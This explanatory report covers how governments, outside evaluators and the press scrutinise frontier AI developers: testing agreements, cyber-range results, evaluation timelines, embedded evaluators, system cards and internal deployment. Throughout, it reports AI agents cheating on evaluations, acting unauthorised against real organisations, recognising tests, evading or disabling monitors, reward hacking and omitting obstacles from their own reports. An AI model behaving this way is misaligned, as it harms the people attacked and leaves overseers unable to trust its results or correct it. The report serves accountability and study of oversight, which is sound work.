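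Developers have reasons to be cautious about giving access. According to Charnock and colleagues, a model's next-word probabilities can help someone work out its size and design, and an evaluator who works with several companies may carry knowledge from one to another. A dishonest evaluator could also use a model without safeguards to plan an attack. Other industries handle similar risks with temporary accounts, supervised reading rooms and confidentiality agreements, and Charnock and colleagues thought AI developers could probably do the same.

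### CAISI and UK AISI

CAISI signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. On 5 May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements cover tests before and after release, joint research and work in classified environments, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

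By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. Developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Specialists from other agencies can take part in the tests and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, so a finding about a pathogen can reach officials who know the subject.

No statute supports these arrangements. The Next Web noted that companies can withdraw at any time and that CAISI has no power to demand a model or block its release. NIST's announcement sets no minimum testing time, does not specify which checkpoint to supply and grants no right to publish. Companies have a political reason to take part, since visible cooperation may help them avoid compulsory testing. Other parts of the government can restrict a model, as the Commerce Department did in June when it used export controls against Anthropic, but that power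 does not oblige a developer to submit a model for testing.

UK AISI also depends on voluntary access. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024), the institute said it focused on models likely to match or surpass the best available. Its purposes included checking companies' claims, but it thought the science was too young for its tests to certify a model as safe.

The institute described three tiers of testing. Automated tests can be run within a few days, or one to two weeks including quality checks and a report. If the results are surprising or worrying, specialists spend one to two weeks trying to get the model's best performance and devising new attacks. The most thorough tier can take several weeks and may include trials that compare people who use the model with people who use only existing tools, such as internet search. Testing in tiers saves time, but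 testers may never look more closely at a dangerous ability that the automated tests miss.

### Testing Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and that it had already found thousands of serious ones. Sceptics thought the company was exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports that some pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well on a range of cyber tests and that its launch had not caused a catastrophe.

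The UK government published the results of an independent test the same month. The test began with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos succeeded at 73% of expert-level attempts. No model had completed any task at that level before April 2025.

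Those challenges test skills one at a time, so UK AISI also used a cyber range, a simulated network on which a model carries out a whole attack. The range, called "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking it over completely. The institute estimated that a human would need 20 hours to finish it. Mythos was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

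Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the chunks of text a model reads and writes. Mythos was still improving at that limit, so an attacker willing to pay for more computing might do better than the testers.

The model failed a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on the systems that run industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the part that resembles an ordinary office network, so the test provided almost no evidence of how well it can attack industrial systems. Summarizing the result only as "failed the industrial test" would have misled readers.

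Anthropic then gave the institute a newer checkpoint of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in May the checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. Luck could explain the rise from the first version's three completions of The Last Ones to six, but the first completions of Cooling Tower also suggest a stronger model. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the first version of Mythos. This supports the sceptics' view that Mythos was not unique, but it also means that two companies had models that could carry out a long attack without human help.

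The ranges were easier than most real targets in several ways:

- The testers told the model to attack and gave it access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain.
- The networks were small and deliberately vulnerable.
- Nobody defended them while the attack was under way.
- The model lost nothing by setting off alarms.

UK AISI therefore concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended business networks once inside them, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The ranges also did not test Anthropic's claim about every major operating system and browser, which the companies with access to the model were better placed to check.

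The institute's shorter tests had become too easy to show how good Mythos was. The institute uses these tests to estimate the length of task a model can complete reliably, measured by how long a human expert would need. Only six of the tasks took experts eight hours or more, and Mythos solved all six every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. The testers could tell that Mythos had exceeded their earlier trend, in which this length doubled every 4.7 months, but not by how much.

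Despite these gaps, the published results include the number of attempts, the steps completed and the test conditions. Senator Warner's claim in June that Mythos had broken into almost all classified systems included none of these details.

### Short windows and changing models

Testers often get much less time than thorough work requires. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists the testing periods that developers and evaluators had made public. An AI model did most of the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so individual entries may contain errors. Many developers do not publish how long their tests last.

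| Model | Tester | Time before release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models | 7 days with an earlier checkpoint |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks of testing |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | Less than a week |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
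| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | About a week |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | 8 days with two checkpoints |

The EU's Code of Practice says at least 20 business days of testing is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. UK AISI estimates that three working days are barely enough to run its automated tests, let alone do the more careful work that a worrying result should trigger. The safety research group Apollo Research decided not to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take a long time to develop. This was more honest than publishing a weak result, but it left the public without an assessment from Apollo.

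A longer testing window does not help if the model changes afterwards. The Mythos results show that a new checkpoint can be noticeably stronger under the same name. Better tools or more computing power can also improve a model after release. Test results should therefore include the date and exact model version, and the developer should tell testers when a change is large enough to justify another test. Under a voluntary agreement, testers may depend on the developer to decide what counts as large enough.

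Models can also distort test results by cheating. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. If a model gets the answer through an unintended shortcut, a score that counts only correct answers will overstate its skill. Testers have to read the record of what the model did, which takes longer than a three-day window allows.

These tests can also be dangerous to run. UK AISI disclosed in 2026 that agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI has since changed its security. A developer deciding how much access to give testers will want to know whether they can contain its model.

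### Who controls the government's testers

The White House took more control of CAISI in 2026. In April it asked the centre's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign days after he started. In June, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told the centre to stop publishing model assessments while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story in the Hindustan Times, reports that White House officials also told the centre to take down its announcement of the May agreements.

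CAISI kept testing models internally, so officials still received results, but researchers, customers and foreign governments lost a source of findings that did not come from the developers. In August, Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

By October the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre, now called CAISSI, to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy. A White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

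The following month, the Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* that the centre's second director of 2026 had resigned after a few months, leaving the head of NIST as acting director. Critics worried that the staff's new informal reporting line to the White House would lead to softened findings. Neither news report describes an altered finding, but outsiders would be unlikely to notice one because the centre no longer publishes.

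One advantage of closer control is that findings reach the White House quickly, which may lead to action. The government could keep this advantage and still protect the testers by letting them record their results before political officials see them, and by publishing a summary on a fixed date. This would prevent officials from quietly rewriting a finding, though they would remain free to disagree with it.

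UK AISI is also part of a government and relies on developers' goodwill, which could make it reluctant to embarrass them. Its record offers some reassurance. In September 2026 it reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (attacks on software that other organisations install) more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. However, the institute says it cannot release all its results because they often contain sensitive material, so the published tests may not be typical.

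The US and British governments have tested models together since 2024, including OpenAI's o1 before its release, and in July 2026 they jointly assessed the cyber skills of the Chinese model Kimi K3. They also compete for early access. City AM reported in September 2026 that Washington had asked to test models before UK AISI does. If developers agree without delaying their releases, UK AISI could lose much of its already short testing window. It would lose less if both countries tested at the same time or the Americans shared their results. US developers have a strong reason to put Washington first, because the US government can stop them from selling their models.

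### Evaluators inside the company

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why a test shortly before release can miss problems. A model can cause harm while the company uses it internally, before any outsider has tested it. Many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. And a model that recognises a test may behave differently than in normal use.

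Outsiders can learn about a developer's procedures by reviewing its internal material. METR reviewed several of Anthropic's Risk Reports, in which the company assesses the dangers of its models. METR also investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. Reviewers can find weak reasoning that testing the model would not reveal. But a reviewer who starts from the company's report may not know what it leaves out.

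An embedded evaluator works inside a developer with continuing access to its models and staff. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give such evaluators access like an employee's, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic described its first arrangements on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or reveal commercial secrets, so it would let evaluators see the material and publish their conclusions.

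Six METR employees now have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Customer data, legally privileged documents and the model's architecture remain off limits. Reuters reports that Anthropic is developing three tiers with different rights to publish:

| Tier | What evaluators see | Who decides what they publish |
|---|---|---|
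| First | Material for a narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Second | More information | The evaluators decide; Anthropic can require cuts, which they can challenge publicly |
| Third | Access like an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

METR is in the third tier. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices, and can require only narrowly defined cuts. METR may publicly question a cut as long as it does not reveal the missing information. This gives readers an independent opinion on whether a cut was reasonable, which they do not get when a developer redacts its own report.

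SecureBio, which has first-tier access, is checking what Anthropic wrote about chemical and biological weapons in its August Risk Report. Since Anthropic must approve what SecureBio publishes, readers should be careful about taking reassurance from a favourable review or from SecureBio publishing nothing. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after the review.

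Financial ties can also compromise an evaluator. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. Yet Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture for its evaluation work and that the two already run a joint business group. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's fees, but a harsh finding could hurt a partnership it wants to keep. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

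METR's six-person team also cannot read everything a frontier developer produces. Jacob Krell, a director at the security company Suzu Labs, compared the team unfavourably with bank examiners, who work in larger teams and follow procedures refined over decades. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he advised readers to treat METR's findings as those of a pilot. METR could help readers do so by stating which systems it examined and which it did not have time to examine. Before the arrangement began, METR had proposed that developers disclose limits on access and allow private interviews with staff.

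On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement fell short of Altman's promise of employee-like access. OpenAI described the arrangement as a first phase and said it met the company's commitments under the White House accord, which calls for less access than Altman promised.

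### Auditors under the White House accord

President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It has four parts. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an outside auditor or evaluator check it again, and have an independent committee of its board receive the reports and make sure the problems get fixed.

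The accord is voluntary. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that it contains no penalties, puts no agency in charge of compliance, names no auditors, and sets no technical standards for their work. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the accord as saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

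Officials and companies met on 3 December to set dates, according to CNA:

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for putting controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls; aim to have the board committee meet to review compliance |

Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection work "as intended", and the company decides what is intended. If the company monitors only some of its agents, an auditor could truthfully report that the monitoring works and not mention the unmonitored ones. The minimum standards due in January could prevent this if the companies agree on demanding ones. The auditor reports to the board committee, and the accord does not require anyone to publish the findings.

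### What each assessor can see

A company can satisfy the accord with an embedded evaluator, so these roles may overlap. Their usual strengths and blind spots still differ.

| Assessor | What it can see that the others usually cannot | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | Classified information about threats, alongside models from five developers | Daily decisions inside a company |
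| UK AISI | British national security information, alongside results from several developers' models | Models that a developer does not offer; daily decisions inside a company |
| Outside reviewer of a risk report | Gaps between the company's conclusions and the evidence it supplies | Evidence the company does not supply |
| Embedded evaluator | Training, internal use and staff decisions as they happen | Classified threats; what other developers are doing |
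| Auditor under the accord | Whether the company's controls work as it intends | Risks that the controls do not cover |

Suppose a developer's model can plan an attack on a power grid, and the company's monitoring fails to notice when an employee asks the model for such a plan. CAISSI could find the capability and judge it against secret information about the grid's weaknesses. An embedded evaluator could notice the employee's request, and an auditor could find the fault in the monitoring. Someone would have to combine these findings to see the whole danger, but the accord does not require the evaluator or the auditor to tell CAISSI anything. The government could therefore test the model without learning that the developer's monitoring had failed.

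## Publishing system cards and reports on internal models

Most people never attend a briefing or test an unreleased model, so they depend on what the developer publishes. A system card comes out with a particular model, while a risk report like Anthropic's can come out without a release. In both, the developer chooses most of the tests and writes the conclusions.

### What OpenAI reports in a system card

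A system card covers much more than dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published on 7 October, has chapters on training data, jailbreaks, health advice and hallucinations (falsehoods that a model presents as fact). Other chapters report whether the models obey restrictions, heed warnings and avoid deceiving users.

OpenAI's card for two later models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, shows how a developer reports danger. According to Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI placed both models at its Critical level for cybersecurity and its High level for biology and chemistry. Astra also reached the High level for AI self-improvement, which concerns how much a model can contribute to building better AI. The card includes several unflattering results:

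- Astra showed more signs than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, of recognising when it was in a test.
- In some tests, Astra was also better at evading a monitor that reads its written reasoning.
- Both models were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work.
- Resistance to jailbreaks had fallen, so OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests the models refuse.

A company has little reason to invent findings like these, so readers can trust them more than reassuring ones. But the first finding also makes the rest of the card less reliable. OpenAI reported that both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. If Astra recognises more of those tests and behaves better when it does, it could score the same and still behave worse in ordinary use.

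Some cards make sense only alongside earlier ones. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, from December 2025, describes the safeguards for GPT-5.2 as "largely the same" as those in the cards for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. This avoids repetition, but readers have to compare three documents to find out what changed.

### Comparing developers on the same items

Developers test different things in different ways, so their cards are hard to compare directly. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) compared 13 companies by checking whether each had published 100 items of information. The items cover the resources used to build a model, the model itself, and what happens after release. Two researchers independently scored every item as yes or no and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then respond, which raised scores by almost 10 points on average.

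The table counts the items that four companies disclosed about their May 2025 flagship models: Anthropic's Claude 4, Google's Gemini 2.5, OpenAI's o3 and IBM's Granite 3.3. Google, OpenAI and IBM submitted their own reports on the 100 items, while the researchers compiled Anthropic's from material it had already published.

| Topic | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities, including test results and whether outsiders can repeat the tests | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
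| Risks, including test results and the names of outside testers | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Safeguards, including how well they work | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Release, including risk thresholds and a log of changes | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Monitoring after release, including incident reports and work with governments | 4 of 7 | 3 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Computing power used to build the model | 0 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 9 of 9 |

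Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed more about risks and safeguards than Google did, but none of the three did well at reporting capabilities. Wan and colleagues counted a test as repeatable only if the company published the test's code and prompts, and many companies publish scores without them.

None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. A model trained on the answers will look more capable than it is. An official who reads that a model scored 80% on questions about pathogens therefore cannot tell how much of the score comes from memorized answers.

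IBM scored 95 out of 100, the index's highest score ever, so a company can disclose nearly all of these items and stay in business. But IBM sells mainly to other businesses and is not racing OpenAI or Anthropic to build the most capable model, so it probably loses less by describing its training. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a low ranking but have little incentive to earn a high one.

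The average score in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) was about 41, down from 58 in 2024, but the drop may overstate how much more secretive companies became. Wan and colleagues kept only 9 of the 100 indicators unchanged and made several others stricter. They also added four companies, which scored 32, 26, 14 and 14. Without those companies, the average would have been about 49.

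Some companies disclosed less in 2025. AI21 Labs disclosed its computing use, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not for its 2025 model. Companies also cooperated less with the index. Of those the researchers contacted, 74% agreed to submit a report in 2024 and 30% agreed in 2025.

Outsiders can run the same test on every company's models once they are on sale. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* describes a tracker from Gray Swan, a startup that says it funds its own public assessments. Gray Swan measured reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in a test to score well without doing the task. GPT-6.2 Astra did this at a rate of 0.8% across 25 scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 at 4.1% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%.

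Two other Google models did best in Gray Swan's test of resistance to malicious instructions hidden in material a model reads. A company that did best in either test could publish only that result and look safest without saying anything false. The reward-hacking scores also call for caution, because Astra may cheat less when it recognises a test.

### Missing cards and the reasons companies gave

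In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its draft safety framework had committed it to share evaluation results. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that Grok 4's cyber abilities exceeded thresholds in that draft. The final framework, which xAI released in August, no longer contained those thresholds.

Google faced complaints in early 2025 about late safety reports. A late report is much less useful to officials and customers, because people are already using the model by the time they can read about its dangers.

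Companies that declined to take part in the transparency index gave various reasons. One said it did not consider itself an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. A third said this sort of transparency did not suit companies that sell to businesses, but the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell to businesses. Being busy is a more plausible excuse for a small company, since participants had to address 100 items in four to six weeks.

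### Did companies keep their promises to the White House?

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether companies kept the eight commitments they began making in July 2023. By 2024, 16 companies had signed. The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in material the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each item independently and agreed 75.6% of the time. Much of the disagreement came from the commitments' vague wording.

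The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple came last with 13%. These scores measure public evidence of compliance. A company could have kept a promise privately and received no credit, because only the commitment on public reporting required it to publish anything.

All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which also helps sell the models. OpenAI scored highest overall but did not earn the point for reporting limitations. This fits the theory that companies readily disclose abilities their audience rewards.

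Only OpenAI and Anthropic received credit for sharing information with the government. Both had signed agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI in 2025, access to their models. Wang and colleagues did not count executives' testimony to Congress or the sale of AI to agencies. They also found no evidence that companies passed non-public information to the government through the institute's industry consortium, which all 16 had joined. Google and Microsoft signed testing agreements in May 2026, so both would probably receive credit today.

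Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. The body of the paper gives 22.9%, but it also reports that 11 companies scored zero and none got full marks, which would make that average impossible. Secrecy is more defensible here, since a detailed account of a company's security could help a thief. But each of the three indicators was met by at least one company, so the others could probably say more without much danger.

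### How firmly companies promise to inform governments

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI developers promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would find and limit catastrophic risks. When Stelling and colleagues assessed these frameworks, twelve developers had published one and six others, including Mistral and Zhipu AI, had not. The researchers used 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework on each criterion from 0%, for no mention of the practice, to 100%, for an exemplary commitment.

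Anthropic did best with 34%, OpenAI scored 33%, and the median was 18%. A framework that combined the best commitment any company made on each criterion would have scored 54%. One criterion asked how firmly a company promises to share information with governments and other companies:

| Company | What it promised | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | To notify a US government body when a model needs stronger protection than its second safety level requires, and to share worrying findings about weapons with AI safety institutes | 90% |
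| G42 | To give the government of the United Arab Emirates more detailed information than the public gets | 90% |
| Amazon | To share information about threats with government agencies and other developers | 75% |
| Google DeepMind | To share listed kinds of information with "appropriate government authorities" | 50% |
| OpenAI | To work with governments and industry bodies, without saying what it would share | 10% |

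Stelling and colleagues gave more credit for firm promises than for phrases such as "may" or "aim to", and 7 of the 12 companies scored 25% or less. Anthropic's promise specifies what triggers a notification and who receives it, so an outsider who knew that a model had met the trigger could ask whether Anthropic had notified anyone. Google is much harder to hold to its promise. It "aims" to tell authorities if a model reaches one of its critical capability levels and also poses a material risk to public safety, but Google decides whether the model poses such a risk and which authorities are appropriate.

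A company can also weaken a promise when it revises its framework. xAI's February 2025 draft committed the company to notify law enforcement "immediately" in some circumstances, but by August the wording was "we may notify".

Stelling and colleagues assessed what companies promised, which can differ greatly from what they do. OpenAI scored 10% on this criterion, yet Wang and colleagues credited it and only one other company with sharing information with the government, and it briefed officials repeatedly in 2026. OpenAI's framework does not require those briefings, so officials should not rely on them continuing.

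Stelling and colleagues work for SaferAI, which helped G42 write its framework, so G42's high marks may partly reflect shared ideas about what a framework should contain. Anthropic's score is for a May 2025 version of its policy. Anthropic replaced that version in February 2026 and dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally, though it explained its reasons at length.

All 12 companies scored zero for promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. Anthropic has since partly made this promise in its agreement with METR.

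### Models that work inside the company

Reports tied to a model's release can miss the work that models do inside the company. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) focuses on models that do "privileged" tasks, such as AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models and maintaining the company's core systems. It includes models that customers can also use, because the same model may have far more access and freedom inside the company.

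A misaligned model in this position could slip weaknesses into the company's code, distort safety research or corrupt the data that trains its successor. State laws and the EU's Code of Practice require some reporting on internal use, but neither sets out in detail what the reports should contain. Charnock and colleagues propose questions in four categories, along with ways to answer them that limit the harm to the company:

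| Category | Example questions | Why answering could be harmful | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How do internal models differ from public ones? How much of the computing spent on running models goes to internal ones? | Rivals could learn about the company's strategy and speed up their own research | Tell regulators first and publish after a short delay; publish only broad figures on computing |
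| Usage | What tasks do the models do? How long do they work without human direction? | Rivals could copy secret methods; a high degree of autonomy could attract criticism | Publish a general summary; give details to trusted outsiders |
| Safety mitigations | How does the company monitor the models? How hard has it tried to defeat its own safeguards? | Attackers, or the models themselves, could learn how to evade the safeguards | Publish how the company trains models to behave; share details of specific safeguards through secure channels |
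| Governance | Which uses does the company prohibit? Who has access? | Weak procedures could embarrass the company, or give it a reason not to examine them | Publish a summary; let outsiders review the rest confidentially |

The remedies address companies' concerns about trade secrets better than their concerns about embarrassment. If a company lets its models work for days without supervision, a confidential report would hide this from the public, but a regulator could still object. Charnock and colleagues accept this, but argue that identifying a problem early is in the company's own interest. That is true if the problem would otherwise cause an accident, but less convincing if the company thinks an accident is unlikely and expects the regulator to slow its research.

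They would give priority to four questions that they consider useful to outsiders and cheap for companies to answer:

- Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and what will it do if it sees them?
- How do the capabilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What share of changes to the process for training frontier models does a human expert review, and how?

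The answer to the last question is a number that can be compared over time. Suppose human experts reviewed 95% of such changes in January and 40% in September. Outsiders would learn that people were checking much less of the process that produces the next model, even if the company released nothing in between. They would still need to know how carefully the experts reviewed each change, so Charnock and colleagues also ask about the review method.

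A company could answer these questions in a section of each system card, which would be convenient but would miss work unconnected to a release. Charnock and colleagues prefer a separate report every 90 days, or sooner if the company significantly changes how it uses its models. They suggest counting a change as significant if it undermines the company's published argument that its internal use is safe. The 90-day deadline matters because a company that judges for itself whether a change is significant may be tempted to decide that it isn't.

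Outsiders may still be unable to check the answers. Charnock and colleagues think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written report could later be used against them. However, a false report can be used this way only if somebody discovers the truth, which is less likely for a model that never leaves the company. Charnock and colleagues also call for stronger outside oversight, and point to a 2026 METR assessment for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each provided access to their most capable internal models.

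### What companies volunteered in 2026

Companies have already answered some of these questions, although they had no specific duty to. Anthropic disclosed that its staff used Mythos Preview widely during the later stages of the model's development. Before allowing this, the company spent 24 hours testing whether the model was misaligned. Anthropic also published detailed test results for the unreleased model, so readers learned of a major advance in hacking ability but could not repeat the tests.

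Anthropic also reported that Mythos made its staff four times as productive on average. This is one of the few public figures on how far a model speeds up research, but its meaning depends on which work it covers. If a model makes programming four times as fast, and programming takes half of a researcher's time, the researcher works only 1.6 times as fast overall. Research could speed up even less if experiments have to wait for computing power. A useful report would state which tasks the figure covers, who judged the improvement and whether the results were as good.

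OpenAI disclosed that researchers used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug the training run for new versions of Codex. It also described how it monitors its internal coding agents for signs of misalignment and which teams respond to problems. In the examples that Charnock and colleagues cite, neither company says what share of training changes humans review.

OpenAI called GPT-6.2 Astra its first "externally released" model to reach the High level for self-improvement, another indication of how far its models can advance AI research. This wording leaves open whether an internal-only model had already reached that level, and if so, when. Regular reports on internal models could disclose this without revealing anything about how OpenAI trained them.

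*As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (Kumari, November 2026) reported that OpenAI had tested its monitoring systems against recorded and simulated incidents, including attempts by agents to evade or disable the monitors. Such test results are more informative than a statement that monitoring exists, especially if the company also reports how many attempts the monitors missed.

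### How much should the public see?

If a company publishes its answers, every audience reads the same version. Researchers can point out errors, and employees can notice when the published account differs from what they see at work. Publication also helps people judge the regulator, because if only an agency receives a worrying report, nobody outside can tell whether the agency acted on it.

Some details would do more good shared privately than published. In 2026 David Rein, a METR employee, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic gave him the access he needed to do this. Giving the public the same access, or publishing a weakness before it was fixed, would have helped attackers too. Companies can also be franker in confidential reviews, because they risk less by showing a reviewer something embarrassing.

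Charnock and colleagues propose a general public report and a more detailed one for regulators and trusted evaluators. But the company decides what the public report includes, so it could easily contain little useful information. A regulator could prevent this by specifying a few facts that the public report must always include.

The share of training changes that humans review is a good candidate for publication because it shows how much control people have kept and would be of little use to a thief or a rival. Public reports should also describe major differences between internal and public models, at least in broad terms, because governments and companies may need time to prepare for new abilities. The designs of monitoring systems should be shared only with people who can test them. A regulator could receive figures on computing power immediately and publish rounded ones a few months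 later, when they would be less likely to spur rivals.

The public version should also state which agency or evaluator received the full report, and on what date. Journalists and legislators could then ask the recipient what it did in response, without seeing the confidential material.

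## What developers tell journalists and what reporting brings out

Few people read system cards, so most of the public hears about a new model through the news. Reporters can also publish what a developer left out, such as a cancelled release or a break-in by one of its models. But developers control early access to their models and decide which employees may speak to the press, so reporters often need the developers' cooperation.

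### How developers deal with reporters

Before a launch, a developer may show journalists the system card or the model under an embargo, an agreement not to publish before a set time. The journalists get a few days to read a long document and call specialists. In return, the developer chooses who sees the material and when the stories appear. A journalist who publishes early will probably be left out of the next preview.

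OpenAI gave several news outlets an early look at GPT-2 in 2019, so their stories appeared on the same day as the company's post. The academics who criticised OpenAI's decision were responding to news that had already spread.

Some embargoes also forbid reporters from consulting anyone else before publication. Charles Seife reported in Scientific American in 2016 that the US Food and Drug Administration had set this condition in 2014, when it gave selected reporters early details of its plan to regulate e-cigarettes. An AI developer that imposed the same rule would get a day of coverage without independent comment.

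In an exclusive, a source gives a story or an interview to one outlet. The reporter gets more time with the source and no competition, but has a reason to keep the source happy. Critics of a company can use exclusives too. In September 2026, researchers who had found OpenAI's agents misusing a German website shared their report only with Reuters. OpenAI complained that Reuters and the researchers had refused to let it see the report before publication, according to NDTV's *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*. The refusal kept OpenAI from publishing its own version first, but also from pointing out any errors before the report came out.

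Officials and employees often speak on background, which usually means the reporter may use the information but not name the source. This lets people speak more freely, but they also risk less if they are wrong. Before Anthropic's chief executive visited the White House in April 2026, an unnamed official told the Associated Press that any new technology the government might use would need a period of technical evaluation. Readers could not tell how senior the official was or whether this was settled policy.

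Developers can avoid reporters by publishing on their own websites or social media. OpenAI responded to the story about the German website with a post on X. It did not immediately answer reporters' questions about what it had known and why it had waited, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges agents’ misuse of German wiki* (2026). A post gives everyone the same text at the same time, but it also lets the company choose which questions to answer.

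Many news organisations also have financial or legal ties to the developers they cover. News Corp, which owns the Wall Street Journal, agreed in 2024 to license its articles to OpenAI, and OpenAI began funding some of Axios's local newsrooms in 2025. The New York Times has sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, and disclosed the lawsuit in *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*, an article on incidents during AI testing. Despite the licensing deal, the Journal still revealed in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved a model. But outsiders cannot see which stories an outlet chose not to pursue, so published articles are only partial evidence of independence.

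### What studies of AI coverage have found

In *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen examined 760 articles about AI that six British news outlets published in the first eight months of 2018. Nearly 60% were about industry products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice the share from academia and six times the share from government. Elon Musk appeared in almost 12% of the articles.

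Companies therefore decided much of what counted as AI news. Reporters did not necessarily believe everything the companies told them, since an article about a product launch can be critical. Counting sources also gives a one-line quote the same weight as a long interview.

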